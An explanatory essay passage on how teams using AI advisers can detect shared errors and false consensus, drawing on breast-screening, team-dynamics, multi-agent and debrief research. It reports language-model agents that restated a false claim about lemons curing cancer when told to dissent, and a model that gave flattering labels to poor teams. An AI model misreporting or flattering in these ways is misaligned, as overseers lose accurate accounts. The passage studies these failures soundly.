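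Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, compared the two arrangements in records from 1.1 million women in England. Overall, the readers disagreed on 3.57% of cases when the software hid the first opinion and 3.37% when it did not. Most mammograms are clearly normal, so these overall rates obscure a larger difference among the women whom the first reader wanted to recall for more tests. In those cases, the second reader disagreed 38.6% of the time without seeing the first opinion and 33.0% of the time after seeing it. That is about one-seventh fewer disagreements, each of which would have triggered an extra review.

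Women whose second reader could not see the first reader's opinion were slightly less likely to be recalled, and the number of cancers the service found did not clearly differ. The centres chose whether second readers could see the first opinion, so other differences between centres may explain some of these results. First readers, who had no earlier opinion to see, also recalled fewer women in the group where the first opinion was hidden from the second reader.

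Changing the order of two readers provides another test. If they judge independently, they should agree equally often whoever goes first. de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, studied 11 readers in Scotland whose software let the second reader look at the first opinion. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is

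(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Of the ten readers the researchers could test, four had an average kappa that differed significantly depending on whether they read first or second. Second readers agreed more with colleagues more experienced than themselves. The study found no link between agreement and the number of cancers detected, so the extra agreement was not clearly harmful.

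Kappa is useful to a loan committee because it can be calculated without knowing how the loans turned out. However, it rises when two people are both right as well as when they copy each other or make the same mistake. A high kappa is therefore a reason to check some of the cases, but it doesn't prove dependence.

Blind repeats also produce false alarms. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, which covered 99,013 mammograms, the second reader's additional recalls led doctors to find 82 cancers beyond the 616 already detected. The second reader also recalled 530 women in whom doctors found no cancer. A second loan committee would also raise some mistaken objections.

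These three studies involved only people. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested second readers who saw marks made by either an AI system or another radiologist. Second readers corrected 213 of the first readers' 446 errors and overturned 68 of their 1,314 correct answers. When first readings were equally wrong, the odds of a correction were about twice as high if the reading came from the AI. Telling second readers that the marks came from an AI raised the share of cases in which they corrected an error, from 13.6% to 19.1%.

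In the other 233 cases, the final answer repeated the first reader's error. Because second readers never judged those mammograms without the marks, the experiment can't show how many of these errors they copied and how many they would have made anyway. Recording each second reader's judgement before they saw the marks would have made it possible to tell the difference.

### How measurement affects what it measures

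If four members each spend five minutes on an initial judgement for each of 50 files a month, the judgements take almost 17 hours in total. Recording judgements on only ten randomly chosen files would cut this to just over three hours, but members might then read those ten files more carefully than the rest.

Writing down an answer can also change the decision that follows. A member who has committed to an answer may be more willing to defend it, or may notice a problem that the summary would have hidden. Either effect could be good for the committee, but its recorded files would then overstate how independent it is on the others.

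A separate initial answer may still reflect the adviser's influence. In the ten-file table, members' initial errors coincided with the adviser's seven times, compared with the 3.6 expected if the errors were independent. Files 8, 9 and 10 may have been hard for everyone, or the members may have learned the adviser's habits from earlier files. The evidence on lost skill raises the same concern. Sánchez reports that the fall in adenoma detection without AI remained after adjustment for other measured factors, although Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting decline in their trial. To investigate the overlap in errors, a team could give the same files to equally experienced people who had never used the adviser. If they made fewer of its mistakes, difficulty alone would be a less likely explanation.

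People may also recognise test cases. None of the radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study reported noticing one, but they saw only about eight each over nine months. Airport officers see many more. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 officers to rate projected images, and 34% of the images appeared to have a visible flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse. This was true of 65% of images when the software added the threat to loose items in a tray, but 8% when it added the threat to a bag.

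Detection rates at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied rose over four years, but they could not tell from the data whether officers had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the test images. They also warn that officers who meet threats only in tests may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contained no test image. A committee member who suspected that the bakery's accounts were a drill might make the same mistake and stop checking them after learning that the bakery was real.

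## What the team's conversation reveals over time

Initial judgements and test files show what members thought before and after a meeting. A record of the meeting can show how their views changed, and it is available long before the outcome of the decision is known. Researchers have therefore tried to detect problems from the pattern of a team's conversation, without knowing whether its decision was right.

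The first step is to turn the conversation into a time series, a list of values in the order they occurred. The simplest series records who spoke at each turn. Another records the kind of remark, such as a question, a new fact, an objection or agreement. A third gives a number for how similar each remark is in meaning to others. Software can produce the first from the sender and time of each message, but the other two require a person or a program to process what people said.

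### Three ways to measure a changing conversation

Entropy measures how varied a stretch of conversation is. If p is each speaker's share of the turns, then

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

When members A and B alternate for eight turns, each has half the turns and the entropy is 1 bit. When all four members speak twice, each has a quarter of the turns and the entropy is 2 bits, the most possible with four speakers. To follow changes, analysts use a sliding window, which drops the oldest turn each time a new one arrives. If A and B alternate for eight turns and C speaks next, an eight-turn window holds four turns by B, three by A and one by C, and the entropy rises from 1 to 1.41 bits.

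Entropy doesn't depend on the order of the turns, but recurrence does. An analyst compares every turn with every later one and marks a match when the speaker is the same. If turn 1 matches turn 5 and turn 2 matches turn 6, a sequence of two speakers has repeated. Determinism is the share of matches that belong to repeated sequences like this:

| Eight turns | Entropy | Determinism |
|---|---|---|
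| A B A B A B A B | 1 bit | 100% |
| A B C D A B C D | 2 bits | 100% |
| A B C D D C B A | 2 bits | 0% |

The second and third rows each contain four matches. The matches in the second row form one unbroken sequence, but in the third row the speakers return in reverse order, so no sequence repeats.

Prediction error measures how far the conversation departs from a forecast based on its own past. Suppose the entropy is now 1.5 and was close to 1.5 at three earlier points. Ten turns after those points it was 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6, so the forecast for ten turns from now is their average, 1.5. If the entropy is actually 0.6 by then, the error is 0.9. The software flags a stretch of conversation when the error exceeds a limit meant to cover ordinary variation.

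Even a strict limit produces false alarms if the software checks it on every turn. If ordinary conversation exceeds the limit on 1% of turns, a committee that discusses 50 files a month, with 20 turns on each, would have about ten false alarms a month.

### What these measures have detected

*Understanding and Modeling Teams As Dynamical Systems* (Gorman, Dunbar and colleagues, 2017) describes a surgical team whose simulated operating room caught fire. About 1,000 seconds into the exercise, the team's turn-taking became disorderly. Determinism dropped, and the prediction error went outside its 99% confidence interval. The method can run while a team is working, so an instructor could step in if the conversation did not recover. But the example covers only one human team, so it cannot show how often the method would miss a fire or give a false alarm.

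*Measuring Real-Time Team Cognition During Team Training* (Gorman, Grimm and colleagues, 2020) analysed medical teams and submarine crews in simulations and detected a significant change in communication around challenging events in every team. Less experienced teams tended to change late, and sometimes ineffectively.

The closest work on mixed teams uses a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience* (Grimm, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments, with 22 and 30 teams. In each team, a navigator and a photographer exchanged text messages with a pilot they believed was an AI system. The pilot was really a trained experimenter imitating one, which let the researchers control when the "AI" failed. Sometimes it misunderstood messages or left a target too early. At other times, a screen stopped showing information that a team member needed.

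The researchers used layered dynamics, an approach that Gorman, Demir and colleagues (2019) had applied to the same kind of team in *Evaluating sociotechnical dynamics in a simulated remotely-piloted aircraft system*. It records the state of several parts of a system every second. The researchers recorded nine signals for messages, nine for the aircraft and 21 for the controls. Analysts can calculate entropy for each of these three layers, or for all 39 signals together, over a 120-second window.

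In the first experiment, entropy was higher when a screen failed than during routine flying, and higher still when the supposed AI failed. Entropy was also higher during failures in the second experiment. But low-, medium- and high-performing teams had similar entropy in both experiments. More change in a team's behaviour was therefore a sign that something had happened, but not of how well the team was handling it.

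Grimm and colleagues also measured how long after a failure the pattern first became unusual, when it peaked and when it settled. In the first experiment, teams whose aircraft layer changed sooner after an AI failure photographed targets more efficiently, with correlations of about −0.33. Message times were much less informative. Of the 192 correlations tested, 48 were for the message layer, and only one of those 48 was significant, fewer than the two or three expected by chance.

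Messages seemed more useful in the second experiment, which included harder failures. When the AI pilot and its instruments failed together, teams whose messages took longer to reach an unusual pattern were less efficient, with a correlation of −0.52. That would be a strong relationship if it held up, but it was one of several hundred correlations tested on at most 30 teams. In some of the others, slower change went with better performance.

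Another obstacle to using this as an alarm is that it requires knowing when a failure began. Grimm and colleagues defined an unusual value by comparing it with other values during the same failure, so that they could time the response to every failure. An alarm for a working team would have to detect the start of a failure on its own.

### When a calm conversation is a bad sign

The aircraft failures were bound to change the conversation, because a photographer whose screen goes blank has to ask colleagues for the missing information. When the loan committee's AI adviser counts a grant as sales, the members see no sign of the error, so they have no reason to ask anything and the conversation continues as usual.

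Suppose the four members discuss the bakery in a fixed order, each speaking twice. The entropy is 2 bits and the determinism is 100%, whether each member checked a different page of the accounts or repeated a line from the summary. Measures of turn-taking can detect a disturbance, but false consensus may not cause one.

A very regular conversation might be a warning sign. *Team Coordination and Effectiveness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2019) compared aircraft teams with three kinds of pilot, ten teams for each. Teams with an AI pilot coordinated rigidly, while teams with an ordinary human pilot were unstable. Teams whose pilot was an expert following a coordination script fell in between and performed best. However, the expert may have improved both the coordination and the results, so the experiment can't show that loosening a rigid team would help it. The AI pilot also predates language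 models and had limited ability to communicate.

*A Methodological Framework to Study Change in Team Cognition* (van Eijndhoven, Wiltshire and colleagues, 2023) illustrates a similar pattern. The researchers had recorded 47 four-person teams playing a spaceship game, and picked two in which the experimenter had disabled one player's controls. They measured the determinism of the members' heart rates, taken together. It stayed between 0.65 and 1 in the team that failed the level, and ranged from 0.18 to 0.96 in the team that completed it. The researchers draw no general conclusion from two human teams, and the successful one was the only team of its kind with usable data.

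In both studies, circumstances changed during the task and a rigid team could not keep up. A loan committee, by contrast, may be calm because the file is easy. Calm is more suspicious on a borderline file, where independent members should disagree, so a monitor would need to sort files by difficulty, as the dissent deficit also requires. None of these studies tested a monitor that sorts cases this way.

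None of them followed a team for months, either. Even the first experiment by Grimm and colleagues had only two sessions, a week or two apart. A monitor that compares each stretch of conversation with the recent past would also miss a slow decline in objections, because objections would have been declining in that recent past too. To detect drift, the committee would have to compare this month's discussions with those from a fixed earlier period, on files of similar difficulty.

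### What people talk about

A program that analyses what teammates say has more information than one that only counts their turns. In *TRIBE*, Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues (2026) studied 111 three-person teams on search-and-rescue missions in the video game Minecraft. Most teams had an adviser, either a person or one of six AI agents. The researchers used software to find recurring topics in the transcripts, then sorted 222 missions into eight groups by how much of the talk each topic took up. Missions averaged 635 points in the best group and 421 in the worst.

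From the first tenth of the transcript, the software correctly predicted the final group for 47% of missions, and from the first half, 90%. Always guessing the largest group would have been right 16% of the time. However, the software was predicting the group rather than the score, and group membership explained only 18.5% of the variation in scores, so the predictions are of limited use as an early warning.

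The method's value depended heavily on the task. In another game, in which teams could talk only while planning, the topics explained 44.3% of the variation. They explained 14.8% in 333 group discussions of the card-turning logic puzzle, where a group can discuss all the right topics and still turn over the wrong card. That puzzle has one right answer and a tempting wrong one, so it resembles the bakery decision more closely than a rescue mission does.

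Other unobtrusive measures are also hard to interpret. *Review on unobtrusive estimation of team processes underlying team situation awareness* recommends analysing the task before choosing any of them, because their meaning depends on the exact situation.

Adding an AI system can also change what counts as a normal conversation for a team. In Jalal-Kamali and colleagues' data, the teams advised by any one of the six AI agents moved between topics differently from teams without an adviser. Teams with a human adviser did not differ significantly from the unadvised teams. Some of these differences may be due to which teams happened to get which adviser, since the unadvised group had an unusual number of strong missions.

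In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) provide firmer evidence because they assigned partners at random. Their 2,234 participants each made advertisements with either another person or a language-model agent. People paired with an agent sent 56% more messages, and a 24% higher share of those messages concerned the content of the work or how to organise it. Pairs of people had a 23% higher share of social and emotional messages. The advertisements made with AI were also more alike.

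The experiment studied pairs, so it can't show how several colleagues talk when an AI joins them. But it does suggest that a committee with an AI adviser should not judge its conversations against a baseline from before it had one, because more businesslike talk and more uniform documents might reflect the new tool rather than a loss of independence.

### Different words for the same mistake

Some monitors measure whether members' remarks are becoming more alike. They use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

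High similarity between remarks can be a good sign. Gorman, Dunbar and colleagues compared two medical teams and found that the experienced team's remarks stayed related over longer stretches of conversation than the novice team's. But similarity would also be high in a committee whose members all repeated the same summary.

Arman (2026), in *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?*, tested whether making answers less alike helps a group to correct an error. The groups consisted of five AI agents, all running on the same model. They discussed a false claim for four turns as if it were true, and then received a correction. Arman measured how tightly their answers clustered with a coherence index:

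coherence index = 1 / (average squared distance from the centre + ε)

The centre is the average of the group's embeddings, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If each embedding has length 1 and the average cosine between different members' answers is c, the average squared distance in a group of n is

(n − 1)(1 − c) / n

For five agents with an average cosine of 0.90, this is 0.8 × 0.10, or 0.08, and the index is about 12.5. If the average cosine falls to 0.80, the index falls to about 6.3. The formula doesn't measure whether the answers are true, or even whether they agree. For example, "The bakery's income is from sales" and "The bakery's income is not from sales" share most of their words and might have similar embeddings.

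When a group's answers clustered too tightly, Arman's system told the agents that they were agreeing too quickly and that each must find a flaw in the consensus. The answers then became more varied with both models tested, but only one model's groups corrected themselves more often:

| | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected the error without the instruction | 43.9% | 27.1% |
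| Corrected the error with the instruction | 61.6% | 26.1% |
| Answers that admitted the error after the instruction | 49% | 2% |
| Answers that kept the false claim in a new form | 24% | 94% |

The first two rows come from 310 discussions in each condition, and the last two from 160 answers given just after the instruction. One false claim was that eating only lemons can cure cancer. When told to disagree, the Gemini agents proposed different biological mechanisms, such as a change in acidity or in how the body breaks down old cells, but in every one lemons still cured cancer.

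The loan committee could do the same. If its members were asked to challenge the consensus on the bakery, one might credit the bakery's sales growth to a better location, another to new ovens and a third to longer opening hours. They would seem to be debating, but all three would still assume that sales had grown.

Arman also had an AI judge score each group's position from −3 (strong support for the false claim) to +3 (strong rejection). After the correction, the correlation between the coherence index and this score was never stronger than −0.23 in any condition, so the wording accounted for at most about 5% of the variation in position. Someone watching only the index would have seen the instruction take effect with both models and might have thought it worked equally well with both.

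Some of the increase in variety may not have come from the instruction, because the system intervened when the answers were unusually alike, and unusually similar answers tend to be followed by more typical ones anyway. That doesn't affect the main result, because the same instruction given at random times also helped the GPT groups and not the Gemini groups. Both models are now old, and the groups contained no people, so the percentages are weak evidence about current advisers or human colleagues. The need to measure variety in wording separately from changes of mind still applies.

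### Tracking positions

A monitor for the loan committee would therefore need to record what each member thinks about the decision and the assumptions behind it at several points in the discussion. A member can move from approving the bakery's loan to approving a smaller one without questioning whether the grant counted as sales.

Changes of position are easier to interpret alongside the reasons for them. If a member moves from declining to approving after a colleague produces a signed lease, the change looks like learning. If the member moves after two colleagues say they agree with the adviser, nobody has added a new fact. A reviewer could count how many changes follow a new fact and how many follow only a statement of agreement. This method is untested, and it would miss private changes of mind and cases like the haulage loan, where nobody changed position.

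Testing such a monitor requires recordings of people. Simulated groups of AI agents would be cheaper, but a monitor tuned only on them could misjudge how much agreement is normal. In Shao's replays of human discussions, groups of agents reached full agreement far more often than the original human groups did.

### AI systems as coders of transcripts

Labelling 1,000 turns a month would take a person many hours. A language model could do it in minutes, but its labels need checking. Arman had one person score 52 turns without seeing the AI judges' scores. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.66 between this person and a judge based on GPT-4o mini, and 0.22 for a judge based on a Gemini model.

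These figures probably understate how well the judges would do on ordinary turns, because Arman chose 29 of the 52 from cases where the two judges had disagreed. The person agreed with the GPT judge on 66% of those and with the Gemini judge on 14%. When both judges agreed that a group had corrected itself, the person always did too. An AI coder may therefore be reliable on clear statements but unreliable on hesitant ones, which is a problem for a team that wants to find half-expressed doubts.

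High raw agreement can hide this weakness. In another of Arman's checks, two AI judges gave the same verdict on 94.1% of turns, but kappa was only 0.62. These figures imply that the judges would have agreed on about 84% of turns by chance, because most groups had not corrected their error and both judges usually gave that verdict. Similarly, in a committee that nearly always agrees, a coder that labelled every remark "agreement" would be right most of the time but miss every objection.

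The finding that 94% of Gemini's answers kept the false claim also depends on labels assigned by an AI. Humans checked the scores for a group's position, but not the labels for individual answers. The gap between 94% and 24% is too wide for modest labeling errors to explain, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

Jalal-Kamali and colleagues found a worse failure when they asked Llama 3.3, a 2024 model, to name their eight groups of missions. At first it gave every group a positive name. When they told it that the names should reflect performance, it called the worst group "Good Communication". It gave the weak groups critical names only after the researchers provided the groups' scores and rankings. They tested just one model, and newer ones may do better, but a model inclined to praise teamwork would be poor at detecting mistakes that a team is comfortable with.

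Before relying on an AI coder, the committee could have two people separately label a sample of remarks, to check the coder's labels against theirs and to see how far people agree with each other. If the coder matched a person on 80 of 100 randomly chosen remarks, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points either way. If one remark in 20 is an objection, a random sample of 100 will include only about five of these important remarks, so the committee should add passages where someone seems to disagree. The coder should preferably not be the model that advises the committee, because that model might label a correct objection to its own mistake as a misunderstanding.

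### What a team gives up by being recorded

Message times are the least intrusive record, and Grimm and colleagues used only these from their teams' chats. At the other extreme, *Bio-behavioral Team Dynamics Measurement System* (2025) describes a system for military training that combines speech with data on brain activity, heart rate, breathing and eye movements. Ju and Aral's platform stored every keystroke, including text that participants might have deleted before sending.

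The less intrusive records are also less useful for finding false consensus, because they do not show what anyone thought. Someone has to read the newest member's words to learn that she noticed the grant and then gave way. Removing names would hardly protect her, because colleagues on a committee of four would recognise the objection. The discussions also contain private information about applicants, who are not on the team and may not know that it records its discussions.

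Recording could even make the problem worse. A member who is reluctant to contradict three colleagues may be more reluctant if the bank keeps the objection on file, especially if managers can use the file to judge performance. The studies described here took place mostly in simulations, games and paid online tasks, where an unpopular remark had few consequences, so they don't show how large this effect would be at work.

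A team could reduce the risk by recording only a random selection of discussions, keeping managers away from individual remarks and deleting the transcripts once someone has coded them. But the codes would then preserve only what the coder thought important at the time, and the loans' outcomes aren't known until a year later. If the bakery then defaulted, a reviewer might find four votes to approve and the label "minor query", with no way to learn that the query had been about the grant.

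## What research on team reviews says they can find

When the bakery defaults, the bank could review whether the committee worked well together or whether it read the accounts correctly. Research on team reviews mostly measures how people perform afterward, and gives little idea of how often a review uncovers a mistake that every member shares.

### Forms of review

The best-studied form of team review is the debrief, or after-action review, in which people discuss a recent event to learn from it. The United States Army developed it in the 1970s. According to *Enhancing your practice*, an article on debriefing in radiology, the Army had relied on lectures by senior leaders, which typically had a negative tone. In the new format, the leader asked open questions and the soldiers worked out for themselves what had happened and why.

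*Learning from safety incidents in high-reliability organizations* lists the four questions that teams usually discuss: what was supposed to happen, what actually happened, why the two differed, and what the team can learn. These questions suit a fire crew that arrived late better than they suit the loan committee. The committee meant to approve a sound loan and believes it did, and for a year after the vote it has no sign of a difference to explain.

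A team can also set aside time to discuss its working methods without waiting for an event. Psychologists call this team reflexivity, which *Fostering Effective Debriefs* defines as the extent to which members openly discuss how they work in order to do better. In 2014, Schippers, Edmondson and West proposed it as a remedy for failures in how teams handle information. Their argument was theoretical and did not measure how many errors such discussions find. In the loan committee, a session like this might lead someone to ask why nobody opens the accounts any more, a question that a debrief on one loan could easily miss.

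In an outside audit, people who took no part in the decisions examine the files. The main studies of debriefs exclude such audits, so they provide little evidence about them. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, counted a review as a debrief only if participants took an active part, aimed to improve rather than to judge, discussed specific events and used more than one source of information. A review in which an auditor reads the files alone and sends the committee a list of faults would not meet the first criterion and probably not the second.

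### How much debriefs improve performance

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 46 samples from 31 studies of debriefs, covering both teams and individuals. The average debrief lasted 18 minutes. On average, people or teams with debriefs scored 0.67 standard deviations higher than the comparison.

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe this as an improvement of about 25%. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.67 moves an average team from the 50th percentile to the 75th, and the other percentages in their paper fit the same conversion. The figure doesn't mean that teams produced 25% more or made 25% fewer mistakes.

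Three studies had far larger effects than the rest, between 2.8 and 4.7. Some of the more striking comparisons depend on them:

| Debriefs | Effect size, all samples | Without the three largest |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Aimed at the team, team performance measured | 1.20 | 0.55 |
| Aimed at the team, individual performance measured | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| With a facilitator | 0.75 | 0.53 |
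| Without a facilitator (two samples) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After simulated tasks | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| After real work (six samples) | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The average benefit remains when the three outliers are removed, but the apparent advantage of matching the measure to the team shrinks from 0.79 to 0.14. The evidence for using a facilitator is also limited, since only two samples had none. Many of the studies did not assign people to debriefs at random, so some of the overall improvement may have other causes.

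A later and larger analysis, Keiser and Arthur's *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (2021), found a similar benefit. It combined 61 studies of 915 teams and 3,499 individuals and found an average effect of 0.79. The two averages are not directly comparable because Keiser and Arthur included more kinds of outcome. *After-Action Reviews* (2021), QIC-WD's summary for child welfare agencies, lists the outcomes as knowledge, task performance, attitudes such as confidence, and processes such as communication.

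Reviews were consistently more effective when they were fitted to whoever was meant to improve, the team or the individual, and when they used an objective record of the event, such as a video. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, however, had found almost no benefit from video and similar aids, with effects of 0.66 when reviews used them and 0.62 when they did not. The analyses also differ on facilitators. Keiser and Arthur found that team reviews worked best when the team led them itself. A highly structured format helped in the military but made little difference in healthcare.

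Australian Catholic University appraised the quality of both analyses, rating the first as modest and the second as lower. It noted that the second analysis did not examine how much results varied between studies and had mixed results from its checks for publication bias. The evidence therefore seems good enough to conclude that debriefs usually help, but the differences between subgroups seem a less reliable basis for choosing a loan committee's debrief format.

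### Better performance with the same shared mistake

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's measures of performance included game scores, simulator reports, hospital records and ratings by experts or by participants themselves. The average effect was 1.07 for ratings and other subjective measures and 0.58 for objective ones. None of these measures is a count of the errors a review found or missed.

A team can improve a great deal without finding a shared error. Suppose the loan committee gets ten of its 50 files wrong each month. Five of the mistakes come from rushed discussion, and five from an AI adviser that counts grants as sales. After a debrief, the members slow down, which prevents four of the five mistakes caused by rushing. The committee's accuracy rises from 80% to 88%, but it still makes all five mistakes that come from the adviser.

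Most of the research also took place where mistakes were unusually easy to see. Forty of Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's 46 samples used simulated tasks. QIC-WD's examples include trainee doctors practising resuscitating a newborn and soldiers on navigation exercises. A soldier who ends up in the wrong place will usually find out the same day, and the designers of a simulation know the right response. QIC-WD also notes that most of the rigorous studies come from training, and it calls for more research in workplaces.

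An objective record helps only if it contains the evidence the team missed. A video of the bakery meeting would show four people agreeing about a one-page summary, but the grant is in the bakery's original accounts. To benefit from Keiser and Arthur's finding, a committee should therefore bring the accounts to the review as well as a recording of the discussion.

Debriefs are better suited to finding mistakes that somebody noticed. The newest member, who saw the grant and kept quiet, might mention it in a meeting meant for learning. A firefighter quoted in *Learning from safety incidents in high-reliability organizations* valued after-action reviews as a chance "to say something without retribution". Tannenbaum and Cerasoli cite research on staff appraisals in which people became more defensive and less willing to share information when they thought the results could be used against them.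 If the bank uses its reviews to decide promotions, staff may withhold the admissions that make the reviews useful.

If nobody noticed the grant, nobody has anything to admit. This is a problem for the advice that teams should lead their own reviews. Self-led reviews did best on measures of learning, but four people who all misread the bakery's accounts may be the least likely to discover the mistake. This is an inference, because the meta-analyses did not compare self-led and outside reviews on shared errors.

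### Repeating the first discussion

A review that is itself a discussion can leave out the same facts as the first discussion. In the haulage example, each private reason to decline had a 40% chance of coming up, so all three came up in only 6% of meetings. With a second meeting under the same odds, each reason would have a 64% chance of coming up at least once (1 − 0.6²), and the chance that all three did would be 26% (0.64³).

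Even that is probably too hopeful, since the second member didn't mention the rent because it seemed minor, and it probably will again. A review that starts from the minutes starts from facts everyone has already discussed. Asking each member beforehand to write down anything they knew that is missing from the minutes would at least give the team something new to consider.

Earlier agreement can also discourage a reviewer who does find something. A reviewer who is right on 80% of files might conclude that the bakery's loan was a mistake. If the four members had judged independently with the same accuracy, their votes would favour approval by 256 to 1 (4⁴). The reviewer's own judgement would count against it by 4 to 1, leaving odds of 64 to 1 that the committee was right. A sensible reviewer would then assume the error was their own.

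If all four votes came from one summary that is right 80% of the time, together they favour approval at odds of only 4 to 1, and the reviewer's judgement cancels them out. The minutes would look the same if the votes were independent. The bank could avoid the problem by hiding the votes until the reviewer has recorded a judgement, as some breast-screening centres do with the first reader's opinion.

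### When the outcome is known

Once loans have succeeded or failed, the bank will naturally review the ones that defaulted. Suppose the committee approved 40 loans, 30 of them on correct figures and ten on summaries that counted grants as sales. Each loan in the first group has a 95% chance of being repaid, and each loan in the second has a 70% chance. On average, four or five loans will default, including three from the second group. The other seven in that group will be repaid, so a review of defaults will miss the errors in their summaries.

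Reviewers may also judge the defaulted loans unfairly. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, once an outcome is known, how predictable it was. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when the result depended partly on chance. Both could lead the bank to criticise careful decisions that turned out badly and copy careless ones that turned out well.

One piece of evidence for outcome bias has recently become weaker. In 2010, Gino, Shu and Bazerman reported that chance outcomes affected people's judgements of how ethical a decision was, especially when they could identify the victim. Li, Moore and colleagues (2025) repeated one of the studies in *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)*, and their main planned analysis did not confirm the result. A single failed replication about ethical judgements doesn't show that loan reviewers are free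 of outcome bias.

Reviewers can protect against outcome bias, if it exists, with little effort. They can read a mixture of repaid and defaulted loans, judge each decision on what the committee could have known, and only then learn the outcome. Including repaid loans would also give reviewers a chance to find the seven misread files.

### Change too slow to notice

Readers can no longer rely on the result of an experiment by Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman, which for years seemed to show that reviewers accept bad work more readily if it gets worse slowly. The experiment's design is still worth knowing because the result has influenced how people think about drift.

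Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, described an experiment in which 76 people each saw 16 pictures of a jar containing about $10 in pennies. Each picture came with an estimate of the amount. To approve it, participants had to sign a statement that they honestly believed the estimate was within 10% of the truth. For half the participants, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the rest, they rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14 in the eleventh. Everyone saw the same inflated estimates in the last six rounds.

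The participants resembled auditors whose clients pay them. They earned 4% of any estimate they approved, but a computer checked one decision in ten and fined them $5 if the estimate was too far from the truth. Knowingly approving a $14 estimate that was too far off therefore earned 56 cents and carried an average fine of 50 cents, for an average gain of only 6 cents.

In the last six rounds, people reportedly approved 52% of the inflated estimates after a gradual rise and 24% after a sudden jump. In a second experiment, 74 people went through 12 such rounds and then estimated for themselves how much money was in four jars. Their estimates averaged $11.14 after a gradual rise and $10.23 after a sudden jump, which suggested that the gradual rise had changed what they saw as accurate.

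A failure to notice small increases is a poor explanation for one result in the first experiment. Approval in the gradual group rose from 26% in round 11 to 61% in round 12, although the two estimates were only a cent apart.

The stronger reason for doubt is that Bazerman no longer stands by the paper's claims. Bazerman reported this in a statement, updated in February 2025, on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report where the data in their joint papers came from. Bazerman had taken part in a direct replication of one representative study from the paper, which did not confirm the original results. Bazerman also reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and that Bazerman had never had access to the raw data. The Atlantic (2025) reports that an internal Harvard investigation concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in four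 papers. The 2009 paper was not one of them, and Gino denies any wrongdoing.

Other experiments on gradual change concern people's own misconduct, and their results conflict. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, people cheated at double the rate when opportunities to cheat started small and grew. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017) reports four experiments in which people were more likely to commit severe corruption when the chance came suddenly than when they had first engaged in minor forms. Neither result shows whether a reviewer would notice someone else's gradual decline.

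The argument that reviews miss gradual change therefore depends less on experiments than on what reviewers compare. The loan committee's required ratio of income to repayments fell by 0.03 a month. Suppose a reviewer questions any change of 0.10 or more. If they compare each quarter with the one before, they will find a drop of 0.09 every time and never object. Comparing current loans with the original standard of 1.50 would show them a drop of 0.12 after four months, which they would question.

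This works for a ratio because the old standard is a number. A standard such as "reasonable sales forecasts" is harder to keep fixed, since reviewers who have read the same AI-written summaries for a year may have shifted along with the committee. The bank could keep a few old files with members' original judgements, and ask the committee to judge the files again without seeing those judgements. If the committee now approved files it once declined, something would have changed, possibly for the better.

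### When teams reconsider their approach

A review can also come when a team is unwilling to change. In the 1980s, the organisational researcher Connie Gersick found that project teams tended to keep their initial approach until about halfway to their deadline, then reconsider it. This suggests holding a review near the midpoint, when members may be readier to question how they work. Gersick studied human groups, so the pattern may not hold for teams that include AI. A team can also change its approach without finding its errors. For example, it might reorganise its meetings and still trust the same faulty summary.

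The loan committee has no deadline and so no midpoint. If teams reconsider because they have limited time left, the bank might create a similar limit by approving the use of an AI adviser for one year at a time, then deciding whether to continue. This is speculative, and the committee could easily come to treat the renewal as a formality.

Problems can go unnoticed for long periods between regular meetings. In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) followed a machine-learning research team that used AI from February to June 2026. The team planned its work by the quarter, reviewed it every two weeks and met weekly. The seven participants described times when everyone believed they were pursuing the same objective but understood the priorities, the next steps or the meaning of success slightly differently. These differences often went unnoticed until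 the next meeting.

The participants thought AI agents made this worse. The agents produced more code and analysis, which widened the gap between what the team had made and what any one person understood. The team also rarely recorded why it had made a decision or which alternatives it had rejected, so anyone who missed a meeting had to reconstruct the reasons by talking to colleagues. Those conversations weren't recorded either. Someone reviewing such a team later would find its decisions but few of the reasons for them.

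Lindley and colleagues call this process drift, but it differs from the slow decline in the loan committee's standard. The researchers' understandings diverged, so a meeting could reveal the differences. When a shared AI adviser moves all four committee members in the same direction, comparing their views at a meeting will not reveal the shift.

In a second team, four scientists had an AI agent ask them structured questions before it began an analysis. Three people gave three different answers to one question, and had apparently not realised that they disagreed. The team discussed its choices and settled on an answer, but much of that discussion never reached the shared files. The third case was the researchers' own group, whose AI agents consulted its written goals first. Those goals often stayed the same while the group's thinking changed, and the newer ideas were scattered across 186 meeting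 transcripts.

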